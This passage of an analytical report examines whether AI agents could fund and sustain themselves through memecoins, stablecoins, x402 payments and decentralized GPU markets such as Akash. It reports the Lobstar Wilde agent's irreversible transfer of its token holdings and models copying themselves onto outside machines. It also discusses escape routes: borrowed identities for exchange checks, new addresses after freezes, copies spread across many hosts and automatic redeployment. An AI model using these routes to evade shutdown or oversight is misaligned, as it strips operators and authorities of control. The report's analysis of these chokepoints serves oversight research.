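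The chance of theft also depends on who has physical access to the machine. Phala's claim that even hackers with such access could not tamper with TEE_HEE is too strong. Flashbots considers attacks by people who can handle the hardware, or interfere with it before delivery, serious enough that it has started a project to build more resistant chips. It is also following an effort to run sealed programs on satellites. Flashbots remains optimistic about TEEs and does not think anything else can replace them.

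Physical attacks are a particular problem for agents because the seal is supposed to keep out the operator, who may own the machine. But most operators probably lack the skill to extract a key.

Sealed hardware can also help people supervise an agent. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* suggests attaching a hardware signature to every action to prove which code took it. It notes that an attacker who controls the machine could rewrite an ordinary log afterwards. Developers could use the same kind of signature to prove that an agent has an override, for example one that lets its operator stop it but not take the money people have entrusted to it.

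## What a fortune in a thinly traded token is worth

Sealed hardware can stop people from taking an agent's tokens, but the agent still needs buyers to turn them into money. Websites usually value a wallet by multiplying the number of tokens by the price in the latest trade. That trade may have been for only a few dollars' worth, and a holder who tries to sell millions of tokens will get much less than that price for most of them. Truth Terminal's wealth was largely in thinly traded tokens valued this way.

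### How a pool sets the price

Memecoins trade largely through liquidity pools. A pool is a smart contract that holds a stock of the token and a stock of a more widely accepted asset, such as SOL. Investors deposit both and earn a fee on each trade. Anyone can sell tokens to the pool or buy tokens from it. In the simplest design, the contract prices every trade so that the product of the two stocks stays constant.

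Take a pool with x tokens and y dollars, where a very small trade happens at a price of y/x. Someone sells it d tokens. It now holds x + d tokens, so to keep the product at xy it must hold xy/(x + d) dollars. The seller receives the difference:

y − xy/(x + d) = y·d/(x + d)

A website would have shown those d tokens as worth d·y/x. The seller therefore gets the fraction x/(x + d) of the displayed value, before fees. The sale multiplies the price by the square of that fraction, because it leaves the pool with fewer dollars and more tokens.

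Suppose the pool holds 1,000,000 tokens and $500,000, so the price is $0.50. A holder with another 1,000,000 tokens appears to own $500,000. Selling them all brings $250,000. The pool then has 2,000,000 tokens and $250,000, and the price is $0.125. Smaller and larger sales to the same pool would go as follows:

| Tokens sold | Displayed value | Proceeds | Share received | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
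| 10,000 | $5,000 | $4,950 | 99% | $0.49 |
| 100,000 | $50,000 | $45,500 | 91% | $0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | 50% | $0.125 |
| 9,000,000 | $4,500,000 | $450,000 | 10% | $0.005 |

No holder can get the whole $500,000 out, however many tokens they sell. Selling in smaller lots doesn't help by itself. Two sales of 500,000 tokens would bring in about $167,000 and $83,000, which again totals $250,000. Waiting between sales helps only if other people buy tokens in the meantime and put dollars back.

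A rising price makes the displayed value more misleading. If buyers push the price from $0.50 to $2, the pool then holds 500,000 tokens and $1,000,000. The holder's million tokens now appear to be worth $2 million, four times as much as before, but selling them all would bring in only about $667,000.

### What GOAT's main pool could pay

GOAT traded at $0.013 on 7 November 2026, and its pool on Raydium, a Solana exchange, held $1.31 million in combined reserves, according to DexPaprika's *SOL/GOAT Pool*. The two sides of a constant-product pool have equal value at the pool's own price, so this one would have held about 50 million GOAT and $655,000 worth of SOL.

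Truth Terminal's foundation owned 5 million GOAT in January 2025. If it still had them, a website would have shown them as worth $65,000, but selling them to this pool would have brought about $59,000, a 9% loss due to thin trading. The fall in GOAT's price would have cost the foundation far more, since the same tokens would have appeared to be worth about $6.5 million at the peak.

The formula matters more for larger holdings. DexPaprika's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT)* values the entire supply at $13.21 million. If everyone who held GOAT sold to the Raydium pool, they would share less than $655,000, or about 5% of their tokens' apparent value. There are other pools, but most of the twenty that DexPaprika lists exchange GOAT for another memecoin, which the seller would then have to sell.

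DexPaprika's liquidity total for all the pools is $577,790, less than its own figure for the Raydium pool alone. DEXrabbit's *WSOL / GOAT Liquidity Pool on Solana* gives $1.43 million for the Raydium pool, close to DexPaprika's figure. Solana Compass' *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Coin Price* also lists a total, $522,966, that is smaller than one of its pools, at $1,020,151. The totals probably count only one side of each pool. Someone selling GOAT can take out only the side that isn't GOAT, so the lower totals are a better guide to what sellers could get.

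Even a patient seller would have found few new buyers. People bought only $10,700 of GOAT from the Raydium pool in the 24 hours before DexPaprika's reading, so the foundation's 5 million tokens were equal in value to about six days of purchases at that rate.

Selling $500 of GOAT to pay for a server would lose less than 0.1% to the formula. Thin trading is therefore a much greater obstacle to an agent that wants to buy a lot of computing at once than to one that sells a little each week, although the weekly seller risks the price falling before it has sold the rest.

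### When a watched wallet starts to sell

The calculations so far assume that nobody else reacts. But the traders who watched Truth Terminal's wallet would have seen any sale.

Suppose that in the earlier example a rival with 1,000,000 tokens hears of the planned sale and sells first. The rival gets $250,000, and the original holder then gets $83,000 for tokens that had appeared to be worth $500,000. Alternatively, the pool's investors might become alarmed and withdraw half of their deposits before anyone sells, leaving 500,000 tokens and $250,000. The displayed price would still be $0.50, but a sale of 1,000,000 tokens would now bring $167,000.

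GOAT provided no direct test of this, because Truth Terminal's wallet sold none in October 2024. The nearest thing was the panic over the bot's typing error, which gave traders much less reason to sell than a sale from the bot's own wallet would have. After the panic, Ayrey promised not to sell his own GOAT until he had published a roadmap, a research paper and an artist's statement. The Defiant also quotes him as saying that misunderstandings about the model could "drive the price up and down really drastically."

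Gifts of new tokens are especially hard to sell. Truth Terminal's gift of SCOOP, which Blockworks valued at $4.4 million, was half of the token's supply. Even if the other half had all been in a pool, selling the gift there would have brought in at most $2.2 million under the formula, and probably much less in reality, since other people held SCOOP too.

### Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift

In February 2026 a stranger received a large holding of an AI agent's memecoin and sold it within minutes. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the agent, Lobstar Wilde, with OpenClaw. On 20 February he gave it an X account, trading tools and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that he told it to turn the money into $1 million and make no mistakes. Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, recalls telling it to be itself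 and have fun.

Strangers soon created a memecoin called LOBSTAR, sent the agent 5% of the supply and arranged for its wallet to receive a fee on every trade. The agent developed a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sending the tokens to someone who had begged it for money on X and posting a mocking comment. The posts attracted traders, whose fees went back into the wallet.

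On 22 February Pash found that the agent had been inactive for more than six hours. One message in its conversation contained a tool name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed, so the provider rejected every request. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts to disk before condensing a long conversation, but it had no such step for a crash. Pash had to start a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent resumed its habit of giving to beggars but did not relearn that it already owned about 52 million LOBSTAR.

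A user called treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only afterwards. It treated the whole balance as the new purchase and sent all of it. The recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000.

A user on X, cited by ForkLog, suggested instead that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread some data and sent 52.439 million. The smaller amount would indeed have been worth a few hundred dollars, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if a thousand times that amount equaled the agent's entire holding. Pash's explanation accounts for why the agent sent everything it held, and he had access to its records.

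Others suspected a publicity stunt. Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*, quotes one skeptic who noticed that the recipient had forwarded the money to a wallet that already held $50,000. This doesn't connect the recipient to Pash, but a stunt would have been cheaper than it looked, because the tokens Pash's agent gave away could not have sold for anything near $450,000 that day.

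### Why the reported amounts differ

Accounts of the intended gift range from $4 to about $320. The agent posted that it had tried to send "four dollars", almost certainly confusing dollars with SOL. Marino and Juels put the gift at $100 worth of SOL. Pash's figure of about $300 in LOBSTAR is the most credible because it roughly matches the request for 4 SOL.

The displayed value of the tokens varies between sources because LOBSTAR's price was moving so fast. The agent wrote of "a quarter million dollars", and PANews' *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde may have "gifted" $250,000* (2026) gives the same value at the time. Godbole describes a transaction record that showed $441,788. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) repeats $441,000, and Pash rounds the sum to $450,000. When SolanaFloor published its article, the tokens appeared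 to be worth almost $550,000.

These figures are easiest to reconcile if, as Oramas (2026) reports in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, the tokens were worth $250,000 at the transfer and over $420,000 later. The record showing $441,788 may then have used a later price, as websites that display transactions often do. This is likely but not certain, since SolanaFloor treats $441,000 as the value at the transfer. Either way, the recipient got between 9% and 16% of the displayed value.

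If he sold everything at once to a single constant-product pool when the tokens were worth $250,000 on paper, the formula implies that the pool held only about 10 million LOBSTAR and $48,000 worth of SOL. His sale would have briefly cut the price by about 97%. ForkLog confirms that the sale drove the price down before it recovered, but doesn't give the size of the drop. He also gave up less by selling early than the later paper value of $550,000 suggests, because the same pool would then have paid him only about $63,000.

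Marino and Juels cite the incident, which they value at $450,000, as early evidence of the harm that agents with cryptocurrency can do. It supports their point about irreversible mistakes, since nobody could take the tokens back, but the agent could have raised only something closer to $40,000 by selling quickly. They also write that the accident raised the price of SOL by 32%, whereas Godbole reports that rise for LOBSTAR, a token with a far smaller market.

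The agent may have come out ahead. The publicity brought new traders, and SolanaFloor reports about $42 million of trading in LOBSTAR within 24 hours. Pash says the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. He doesn't break this down, but a 0.6% fee on $42 million of trading would come to about $250,000. If the fees were paid in SOL, as is common, the agent could spend them without selling any LOBSTAR.

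An agent can therefore earn fees from a memecoin that it could never sell in bulk, but only while traders remain interested. GOAT's Raydium pool had $15,820 of trading in the day before DexPaprika's reading, and a 0.6% fee on that would be $95.

### Bitcoin, ether and stablecoins

Thin trading limits memecoin wealth much more than cryptocurrency wealth in general. Bitcoin, ether and the largest stablecoins have deep markets, with many buyers ready to pay close to the current price. The ether that a thief took from AIXBT would have sold for nearly its displayed value of about $100,000, while treasure David got less than half that for LOBSTAR that appeared to be worth several times as much as the ether. Pash's original gift of $50,000 in SOL also had more buying power than all the LOBSTAR the agent gave away.

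A sale of about $40,000 disrupted the market for LOBSTAR, while bitcoin trades on a much larger scale. According to a market note published alongside Godbole's report, an exchange forcibly closed a single bitcoin futures position worth $61.5 million that same weekend, amid roughly $468 million of forced closures across cryptocurrency markets. Bitcoin fell by about 6% between Saturday and Monday. The comparison is rough, because closing a futures position is not the same as selling coins, and other things also affected bitcoin's price.

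Prices can fall sharply even in a deep market. Bitcoin was then about 48% below its record of the previous October, so an agent that had saved a year's rent in bitcoin at the peak would have had about six months' rent left. Stablecoins largely avoid this problem, although converting them to ordinary money may involve an exchange's identity checks.

An agent with a memecoin fortune could sell it for one of these currencies a little at a time, or look for a private buyer, as Truth Terminal's foundation did for its Fartcoin. But people arranged that sale, and the buyer had to trust them to deliver the tokens.

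## Exchange identity checks and frozen stablecoins

An agent that has swapped its memecoins for stablecoins no longer depends on finding buyers, but an exchange can still refuse to convert the stablecoins to ordinary money. That matters only if the agent, or somebody it pays, needs ordinary money. The issuer can also freeze the stablecoins wherever they are held, including in the agent's own wallet, so the agent can't spend them.

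### What exchanges check

Someone who opens an account at a regulated exchange normally gives a name, date of birth and address, and sends a photograph of a passport or similar document. Many exchanges also ask for a live picture of the customer's face. A company must supply its registration papers and name the people who own or control it. The exchange compares these names with sanctions lists and may ask where a large deposit came from.

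The checks continue after the account is open. Since anyone can read a blockchain, the exchange can trace a deposit back through earlier addresses and look for links to a known theft or fraud. If it finds one, it can hold the money, question the customer and report the case to the authorities.

ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, asked Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, about its transactions with Huione Group, which the US government had identified as a high money-laundering risk. Binance replied that it cannot stop the money from arriving. But an exchange controls the keys to its customers' deposit addresses, so it can still refuse to pay the money out.

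In the United States, these duties fall on businesses that handle cryptocurrency for other people. Allen and colleagues trace this to guidance issued in 2013 by FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau. FinCEN treated "exchangers" and "administrators" of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not "users", such as people who spend coins they own. An agent that pays from its own wallet is much like a user, so its payments can avoid these checks until the money reaches an exchange.

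### Names that travel between firms

Banks pass on their customers' names when they send payments to one another, and governments have extended this practice to cryptocurrency through what the industry calls the travel rule. Suppose a customer of one exchange sends $5,000 in stablecoins to a customer of another. The blockchain transaction contains only addresses and an amount, so the sending exchange sends a separate message with both customers' names. The receiving exchange checks the recipient's name against its own records and screens the sender before it releases the money.

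The US version of the rule has long applied to transfers of $3,000 or more. The EU's Regulation 2023/1113, which took effect on 30 December 2024, has no minimum for transfers between firms. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a private wallet, the firm must also assess whether the customer owns or controls that wallet. EU Regulation 2024/1624 is due to ban cryptocurrency firms from keeping anonymous accounts from 10 July 2027.

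If an agent pays another private wallet from its own, there is no firm at either end to send the message. The rule does apply when an agent deals with an exchange's customers. In the EU, someone who paid the translation agent from an exchange account would have to tell the exchange whose wallet they were paying, and would presumably name the operator.

### Why an agent cannot pass in its own name

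Clarke, in *Can AI Agents Buy Crypto?*, a guide for the payments company Banxa, explains that identity checks assume the customer is human. The exchange has to verify who the customer is, trace the source of their money and have somebody to hold responsible. An agent has no passport or legal personality, and owning a wallet does not give it either one. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* adds that before dealing with an agent, a conventional financial firm would also have to decide what the agent may do and who is liable for its mistakes.

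In practice, an agent uses an account that a person has already opened, as with Coinbase for Agents. That person can withdraw the agent's access, so the account is useless to an agent trying to keep running when its operator wants to stop it. Registering a company does not solve this, because the exchange will ask who owns or controls it.

Human criminals sometimes pass exchanges' identity checks with false or borrowed identities, and an agent might do the same. Identity checks have so far hindered models that tried to copy themselves onto outside machines, but models are improving too fast to rely on this. An agent is more likely to get through by using a willing person's name than by forging an identity, since Truth Terminal easily found people who wanted to help it.

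### How an issuer freezes an address

The contract for USDC, Circle's dollar stablecoin, keeps a list of balances and a blocklist. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* describes a "blocklister" role whose holder can add addresses to the blocklist. Before each transfer, the contract checks the sender and recipient against the blocklist and rejects the transfer if either is on it.

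Blocking an address stops its USDC payments even though the owner's private key still works. Keeping the key in sealed hardware does not prevent this. In February 2026 Coinbase launched wallets for agents, with the keys stored in trusted execution environments so that, according to Clarke, the company providing the wallet does not hold them. If such a wallet's address were blocked, the agent could still sign USDC payments, but the contract would reject them. The agent would also lose any USDC income it expected at that address, though it could still spend other currencies held there, such as ether.

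Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, often destroys the tokens it freezes and issues new ones in their place, which lets it return stolen money. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* reports that Tether destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025.

Circle generally waits for an order from a court or regulator before freezing tokens, and then leaves them where they are. In ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*, New York prosecutors assert that Circle did not honour court orders to return stolen funds. They suggest that its motive is to keep earning interest on the reserves behind frozen tokens. Either company's method would cut an agent off from its money, but the difference would matter more to people the agent had cheated, such as depositors in a pyramid scheme.

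The US GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025 and must take effect by 18 January 2027, requires stablecoin issuers to have the technical means to freeze or destroy their tokens and to obey lawful orders to do so. According to the definition quoted on a law firm's page, *Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle*, such an order must come from a court or an authorised federal agency, be open to review or appeal, and specify the stablecoins or accounts "with reasonable particularity". A court therefore probably could not order Circle to freeze whatever a runaway agent owned until somebody had found the agent's addresses.

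### How much the issuers have frozen

In April 2026 Tether said it had frozen more than $4.4 billion in total, including over $2.1 billion connected to US authorities. It said it had worked with police and other agencies in 65 countries on more than 2,300 cases.

Outside counts are lower and do not agree with one another. Batycka, in *Tether freezes 30x more value than Circle as stablecoin blacklists surge*, reports figures for 2023 to 2025 from AMLBot, a company that traces cryptocurrency. ForkLog cites another tracing company, Elliptic, which counted the wallets that all stablecoin issuers had blacklisted by the end of 2025. The analysts may differ in how they treat tokens that Tether has destroyed or addresses it has unblocked, and Tether's own total covers a longer period. Dividing each amount by the number of addresses gives fairly similar averages:

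| Count | Amount frozen | Addresses | Average per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether, 2023–2025 (Batycka) | $3.3 billion | 7,268 | $454,000 |
| Circle, 2023–2025 (Batycka) | $109 million | 372 | $293,000 |
| All issuers, to the end of 2025 (ForkLog) | $2.5 billion | 5,700 | $439,000 |
| Tether, 12 months to about mid-2026 (EMM Legal) | $2.24 billion | 4,858 | $461,000 |

A few very large freezes probably raise these averages a good deal, but issuers still seem to act mostly on sums far larger than an ordinary agent would hold. The translation agent might never have more than a few hundred dollars. Circle could freeze its address as easily as a thief's, but somebody would have to report the case to Circle and, in most cases, get an order.

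### The Binance theft

A theft from Binance in October 2026 showed that an issuer can freeze stolen stablecoins quickly, but nobody can freeze coins that have no issuer. On 29 October, attackers took as much as $5.5 billion from the exchange's hot wallets, which it keeps online to pay customers. Weeks and Kharif (2026), in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*, attribute the theft to North Korea and describe Binance asking two other companies for help.

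Circle and Tether froze more than $2.38 billion that day, according to Reuters' *Tether, Circle freeze $2.38 billion after Binance reports security incident* (2026). EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) reports that Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, said they did so within roughly the first hour. This freeze was more than half as large as everything Tether reported it had frozen up to April. The two sums total about $6.8 billion, excluding Circle's earlier freezes and any others made between April and October. Some of the October money may since have gone back to Binance.

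White (2026), in *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance*, estimated on the day of the attack that the attackers still controlled between $1.5 billion and $3 billion. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* (2026) reported that they might hold $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether that no issuer could freeze.

White also warns against the larger reported totals. Arkham's figure of about $5.9 billion included tokens that their issuers had already frozen, as well as thinly traded tokens valued at prices the attackers could never get.

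No company could freeze the bitcoin or ether because no company issues them. Bitcoin's balances are not recorded in a contract with an administrator, and its rules include no blocklist.

The remaining option is to track the money and wait. Redbord said that further recovery depended on finding the funds at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure them. The FBI was in the same position in February 2025, after North Korea took about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. In *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the bureau said that the thieves had already converted some of the money to bitcoin and other assets, asked private companies for help, and predicted that the thieves would eventually convert the money to ordinary currency.

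A government that steals billions in cryptocurrency will eventually need an exchange, or someone with access to one, because it wants to buy things from people who don't take bitcoin. An agent has much narrower needs, and might never have to use an exchange if the suppliers of its computer and its model accept cryptocurrency.

### Paying suppliers directly with x402

The x402 protocol, which Coinbase started, lets a program buy something online without opening an account. Valentin, in *The Agent Economy*, an article for the software company Splunk, sets out the exchange:

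1. An agent asks a server for something, such as a weather forecast or the use of a model.
2. The server replies with the code 402 and states the price, the currency, the blockchain and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment, normally in stablecoins.
4. The agent repeats its request and includes proof of payment. The server checks the proof and delivers.

The seller learns the agent's address but needs no name, card number or password. Large companies have taken up the idea. On 14 July 2026, the Linux Foundation, which looks after many shared software projects, announced that a new x402 Foundation was operating. Its founding members include Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon Web Services.

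Figures for x402's use vary. Clarke reports that it had carried over $600 million by early 2026, but also that 69,000 active agents had made about 165 million payments by 21 April, worth some $50 million in all. The first total is over twelve times the second despite its earlier date, so either the two totals cover different things or one of them is wrong.

The lower figure is easier to believe because it implies an average payment of 30 cents, close to the average in separate data reported by Valentin. Those data show 75 million payments worth $24 million over 30 days, or 32 cents each. He also repeats Coinbase's claim of more than 169 million payments between 590,000 buyers and 100,000 sellers in the protocol's first year.

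If those numbers are comparable, x402 was handling payments at more than five times its first-year rate by the time Valentin wrote. But the number of payments is a poor measure of demand, because a developer who runs both an agent and the server it pays can generate thousands of transactions cheaply. An address also does not necessarily represent a separate buyer. Clarke quotes CoinDesk's March 2026 finding that demand for the protocol was not there yet.

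The amounts are also tiny compared with the wider market. At $24 million a month, x402 would carry less than a thousandth of one percent of the roughly $33 trillion in stablecoin payments that Valentin gives for 2025. On Clarke's lower figure, the average agent had spent about $725, which would pay for a small server for some months but not for the hardware that a capable model needs.

### Whether an agent needs ordinary money at all

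An agent already doesn't need an off-ramp for small purchases. It can earn stablecoins from its customers and spend them on data and model calls without using an exchange. Marino and Juels expect exchanges to become less necessary generally as stablecoins spread. A host that rents out computers may do its own identity checks, but these would apply whatever the currency.

A supplier such as a data centre has to pay its staff and electricity company in ordinary money, so it must convert at least some of the stablecoins it receives. Its exchange knows the data centre's name and can trace the payments back to the agent's address. If investigators have linked that address to a fraud, the exchange may hold the data centre's money while it makes enquiries, which gives the data centre a good reason to refuse that customer in future.

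This constraint is real but weak. It works only after somebody has identified the address as suspicious, and even then the exchange doesn't learn who or what controls the wallet. It would weaken further if suppliers could pay their own bills in stablecoins.

An agent that avoids exchanges in this way relies more on stablecoin issuers. Almost all x402 payments are in USDC, as Clarke reports, because agents need stable prices. USDC suits agents best and is the currency their suppliers are most likely to accept, but it is also the kind that a company can freeze in an hour. Some stablecoins run on smart contracts without a company in charge, but agents seldom use them.

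An agent could keep its savings in bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze, and accept the changes in price, but it would still need stablecoins to pay most of its suppliers. To avoid freezes altogether, it would have to find customers and suppliers willing to deal in something else, and there are currently far fewer of them. The claim that cryptocurrency gives agents money no institution can stop is therefore true of bitcoin but mostly false of the money agents actually use.

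### Uneven checks and late freezes

Marino and Juels reply that these controls work much better in theory than in practice. Exchanges in some countries enforce identity checks poorly, and some stablecoin issuers are laxer than others. Marino and Juels also point out that criminals still like to launder money through stablecoins, which would be unlikely if issuers froze funds quickly and reliably.

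CryptoSlate reports allegations that Circle acted too slowly in 15 thefts since 2022, involving a total of $420 million. In one of them, an attack on the trading platform Drift in spring 2026, Circle did not block the movement of about $230 million in stolen USDC. Critics were especially annoyed because Circle had frozen the wallets of a group of legitimate businesses only days before.

AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* describes how Circle blocked 16 addresses on 23 March under a sealed order from a US civil court, without warning their owners. None belonged to a sanctioned organisation or a known hacker. One was a smart contract that connects Ethereum to another blockchain, the Internet Computer, and the block stopped thousands of people with no part in the lawsuit from withdrawing their USDC through it.

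Such mistakes can be hard to reverse. Tether has unblocked only 3.6% of the addresses it ever blacklisted, according to EMM Legal, though most of the others may well have deserved to be blacklisted. Builders who want neutral infrastructure could fairly argue that freezes threaten honest agents as much as dishonest ones. The episode also shows that an issuer can freeze stablecoins in a smart contract as easily as in a person's wallet, so a programmable account would not protect an agent's stablecoins.

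A late freeze works better against an agent than against a thief, however. A thief has to move the money only once, so a freeze that comes a day later achieves nothing, but an agent has to pay its bills every month to keep running. Suppose the translation agent has $500 in USDC, enough for two months, and Circle blocks its address three weeks after someone complains. The agent can't spend what is left, and its customers' next payments fail. Unless it has other money, it will lose its server when the rent is due.

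The agent might recover by starting again with a new address, because a freeze applies to an address, not its user. Investigators would then have to find the new address, which can take months of tracing when they are pursuing a thief. But an agent that sells translations to the public has to tell every customer where to pay, so an investigator could get the new address by ordering a translation.

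## How decentralized compute markets work and what they can run

An agent that can spend its money still needs someone to rent it a computer. Decentralized compute markets use shared software to match renters with many unrelated computer owners and pass on the payments. Akash, one of these markets, has published enough detail for an outsider to follow a rental from start to finish. Two other well-known networks, io.net and Bittensor, give the companies behind the software more control than Akash does.

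### Renting a machine on Akash

Suppose somebody wants to run an open-weight model on an H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that Nvidia makes for data centres. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the rental goes like this:

1. The renter writes a file that lists the software to run, the processors, memory and storage it needs, and the most the renter will pay. The renter submits this request to the Akash blockchain with a deposit of at least 5 ACT, a credit worth about a dollar each.
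2. The request stays open for about five minutes. Hosts, who own the machines, run software that bids automatically if they can meet it. Most bids arrive within two minutes, and none can exceed the renter's maximum.
3. The renter accepts a bid, which need not be the cheapest. The blockchain records a lease that fixes the price and reserves the machine.
4. The renter sends the host a fuller set of instructions, called a manifest, which never appears on the blockchain. The host downloads the software and starts it, usually within a minute.
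5. About every six seconds the blockchain adds a block and pays the host a little from the deposit.
6. The lease ends when the renter or the host closes it, or when the deposit runs out. Any unspent deposit goes back to the renter.

Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing* gives an average of $2.73 an hour for an H100 in late November 2026. That is just under half a cent per block, so the minimum deposit would last less than two hours. Renters can add to the deposit but have to watch the balance themselves, because Akash sends no automatic warning. When the balance reaches zero, the software stops immediately and the renter has to start again with a new request, which an agent could not do if its only copy was on that machine.

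Javed explains in *Q1 2026 Report* that since 23 March 2026, a renter's payment has been used to buy AKT, Akash's own token, on the open market and destroy it to create the credit, ACT. Users can't transfer ACT to each other, but hosts can convert their earnings back into AKT at the current price. A sudden fall in AKT's price therefore doesn't raise the rent halfway through a lease.

### Cards, wallets and request forms

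Akash's main website asks renters for an email address and a credit card, while a separate application needs only a cryptocurrency wallet. Akash Network's *Console Split*, the proposal to separate the two, calls the wallet version a core property of the network. But it also reports that card users accounted for over 85% of spending through the website when it still offered both payment methods, a figure that excludes renters who deal with the blockchain directly. Even so, most of Akash's paying customers seem to want a cheap GPU and not to mind giving a card number for it.

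The network's nodes record requests, bids and leases on the blockchain, so no company can turn away a request there. The software still has a main developer, Overclock Labs, which asks the community to vote to fund its work, as in Polkachu's *Prop 333*. The developers could presumably add identity checks if the community wanted them.

Some hardware is also harder to rent without permission. In November, Akash's price list gave no price for Nvidia's newest chips, such as the B200 and B300, and directed customers to request access. Companies that want a whole cluster ask for a quotation and agree to a fixed term. A salesperson presumably reads these requests, so an agent looking for the best machines would have to persuade that person.

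### What a host can see and stop

Most Akash hosts are data centres or other businesses that run servers. Javed describes a newer programme, Homenode, which opened sign-ups in early 2026 to people with powerful gaming GPUs at home. Every machine on a decentralized network is in some country and has an owner, so it is still subject to the law. Wu finds that most of these machines are in OECD countries, which generally have courts able to order a host to stop.

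A host can learn a lot about what it is running. The manifest names the software and, according to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*, includes its environment variables. Developers often use these settings for passwords and keys. If a developer passed an agent its private key this way, the host could read it and take the agent's money. Akash's founder, Greg Osuri, writes in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* that renters used to rely on hosts' reputations, on audits, and on the assumption that hosts had neither time nor reason to look. Akash now offers sealed processors as an experimental option, but few hosts have them.

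Stopping a job is even easier, because a host can close the lease with one command and a numbered reason. Akash Network's *Lease Management* lists one code for an "unspecified provider reason". Hosts can also refuse specific software, so if a harmful agent became well known, each host could block its published version.

Since June 2026 renters have been able to ask hosts for notice before they close a lease. Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation* sets the permitted notice period at between one hour and 30 days. If a host has agreed to a day's notice, the blockchain rejects any attempt to close the lease sooner, and the host continues to earn the full rent. An agent could use the day to move to another host. But the blockchain controls only the lease, so a host can still stop the agent by unplugging the machine.

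When a host ends a lease, the renter has to send a new instruction to reopen the bidding, but another program can do this automatically. At a hackathon in February 2026, a team built AkashGuard, which checks its services every 30 seconds. If one has failed, AkashGuard closes it, accepts a new bid and waits for the replacement to start, without human involvement. The team wanted to keep websites up overnight, but the same technique would help an agent keep running after losing a host, as long as the monitoring program ran somewhere else.

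A host can stop only the copy of an agent running on its own machine, so anyone trying to stop an agent with copies on ten hosts' machines would have to find and persuade all ten hosts.

### How io.net and Bittensor differ

io.net pools GPUs from data centres, cryptocurrency miners and private owners, but it works more like an ordinary cloud company. Customers open an account on its website, and the company's software groups machines into a cluster for them. The company could therefore turn a customer away even if every host were willing. The hosts, for their part, can switch off their machines just as Akash's can.

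Bittensor is a collection of markets that share a token, TAO. Each market, called a subnet, has its own task and rules. Participants called validators score the hosts' work, and the blockchain pays out new TAO according to the scores. A subnet called Chutes sells inference, so its customers send prompts and receive answers without choosing a machine. Another, Lium, rents out the machines themselves. Whoever runs a subnet's website decides how customers sign up and pay, so the requirements can differ between subnets.

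Lium relies on punishment to deter hosts from misusing their access. Its *Rental Workload Privacy* forbids them to inspect, copy or interfere with a customer's software, and since 19 August 2026 the penalty has been a permanent ban. Hosts can probably inspect the software, since Lium would otherwise have little need for the rule. The ban also means that somebody at Lium can exclude people from the network, so it is less decentralized than the term "decentralized compute" suggests.

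### How much computing is really for rent

Registered device counts can greatly overstate the size of these networks. io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, but Wu found that only about 2,000 to 7,000 of them, or 0.6% to 2.1%, are active on a typical day. The total still includes devices that left long ago and the many fake ones that an attacker added in 2024.

Akash Network is smaller, and its numbers are more believable. It reported more than 1,000 GPUs for 2025, with an average of 60% in use. In mid-2026, a dashboard tracking the network showed 61 active hosts and 217 available GPUs, according to AMBCrypto. The 217 figure may exclude GPUs that were already rented.

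In *Akash Network*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel reviewed Akash for ClusterMAX, a rating of GPU clouds. They could not get an H100 or its successor, the H200. They then requested an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, but gave up after a few hours without a bid and concluded that Akash was "basically not ready for any workloads". Availability has probably improved since, because Akash calculates its listed prices from recent bids and by November 2026 it listed one for the H100. But an average price doesn't show how many GPUs are free, so an agent that had lost its host might have money and find nothing to rent.

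Revenue measures use better than device counts do. TokenPost, summarising a report by the research company Messari, puts Akash's lease revenue at $253,250 for the first quarter of 2026, down 45% from the previous quarter. Wu gives about $1 million for the first quarter of 2025. The $5 million of spending highlighted in Akash's own report for early 2026 is the total since the network began. At the November price, $253,250 would keep about 43 H100s running for the quarter. An average of 583 leases were active at once, so each brought in less than $5 a day on average, while a single H100 cost $66 a day. Most renters must have wanted something much less powerful than an H100.

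According to Wu, Bittensor took in far more in the same quarter, $43 million across all its subnets. But Chutes paid out 20 to 40 times as much in token rewards as it earned from customers. In effect, investors who buy TAO pay for most of the customers' inference. Wu points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google also subsidised their cloud businesses at first. But Bittensor's subsidy depends on the price of a token, and in December 2025 the network halved the number of new TAO it issues each day. An agent that could barely cover its costs at subsidised prices might not survive if the subsidy ended.

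### Why the price per GPU-hour misleads

Akash's price of $2.73 an hour for an H100 is 19% below the market median of about $3.39 cited by Narahari (2026) in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*. It is 78% below the highest price Narahari found at the largest cloud companies, about $12.29. Akash has advertised average savings of 70–85% relative to Amazon, which may be true, but customers can also find cheaper providers than Amazon.

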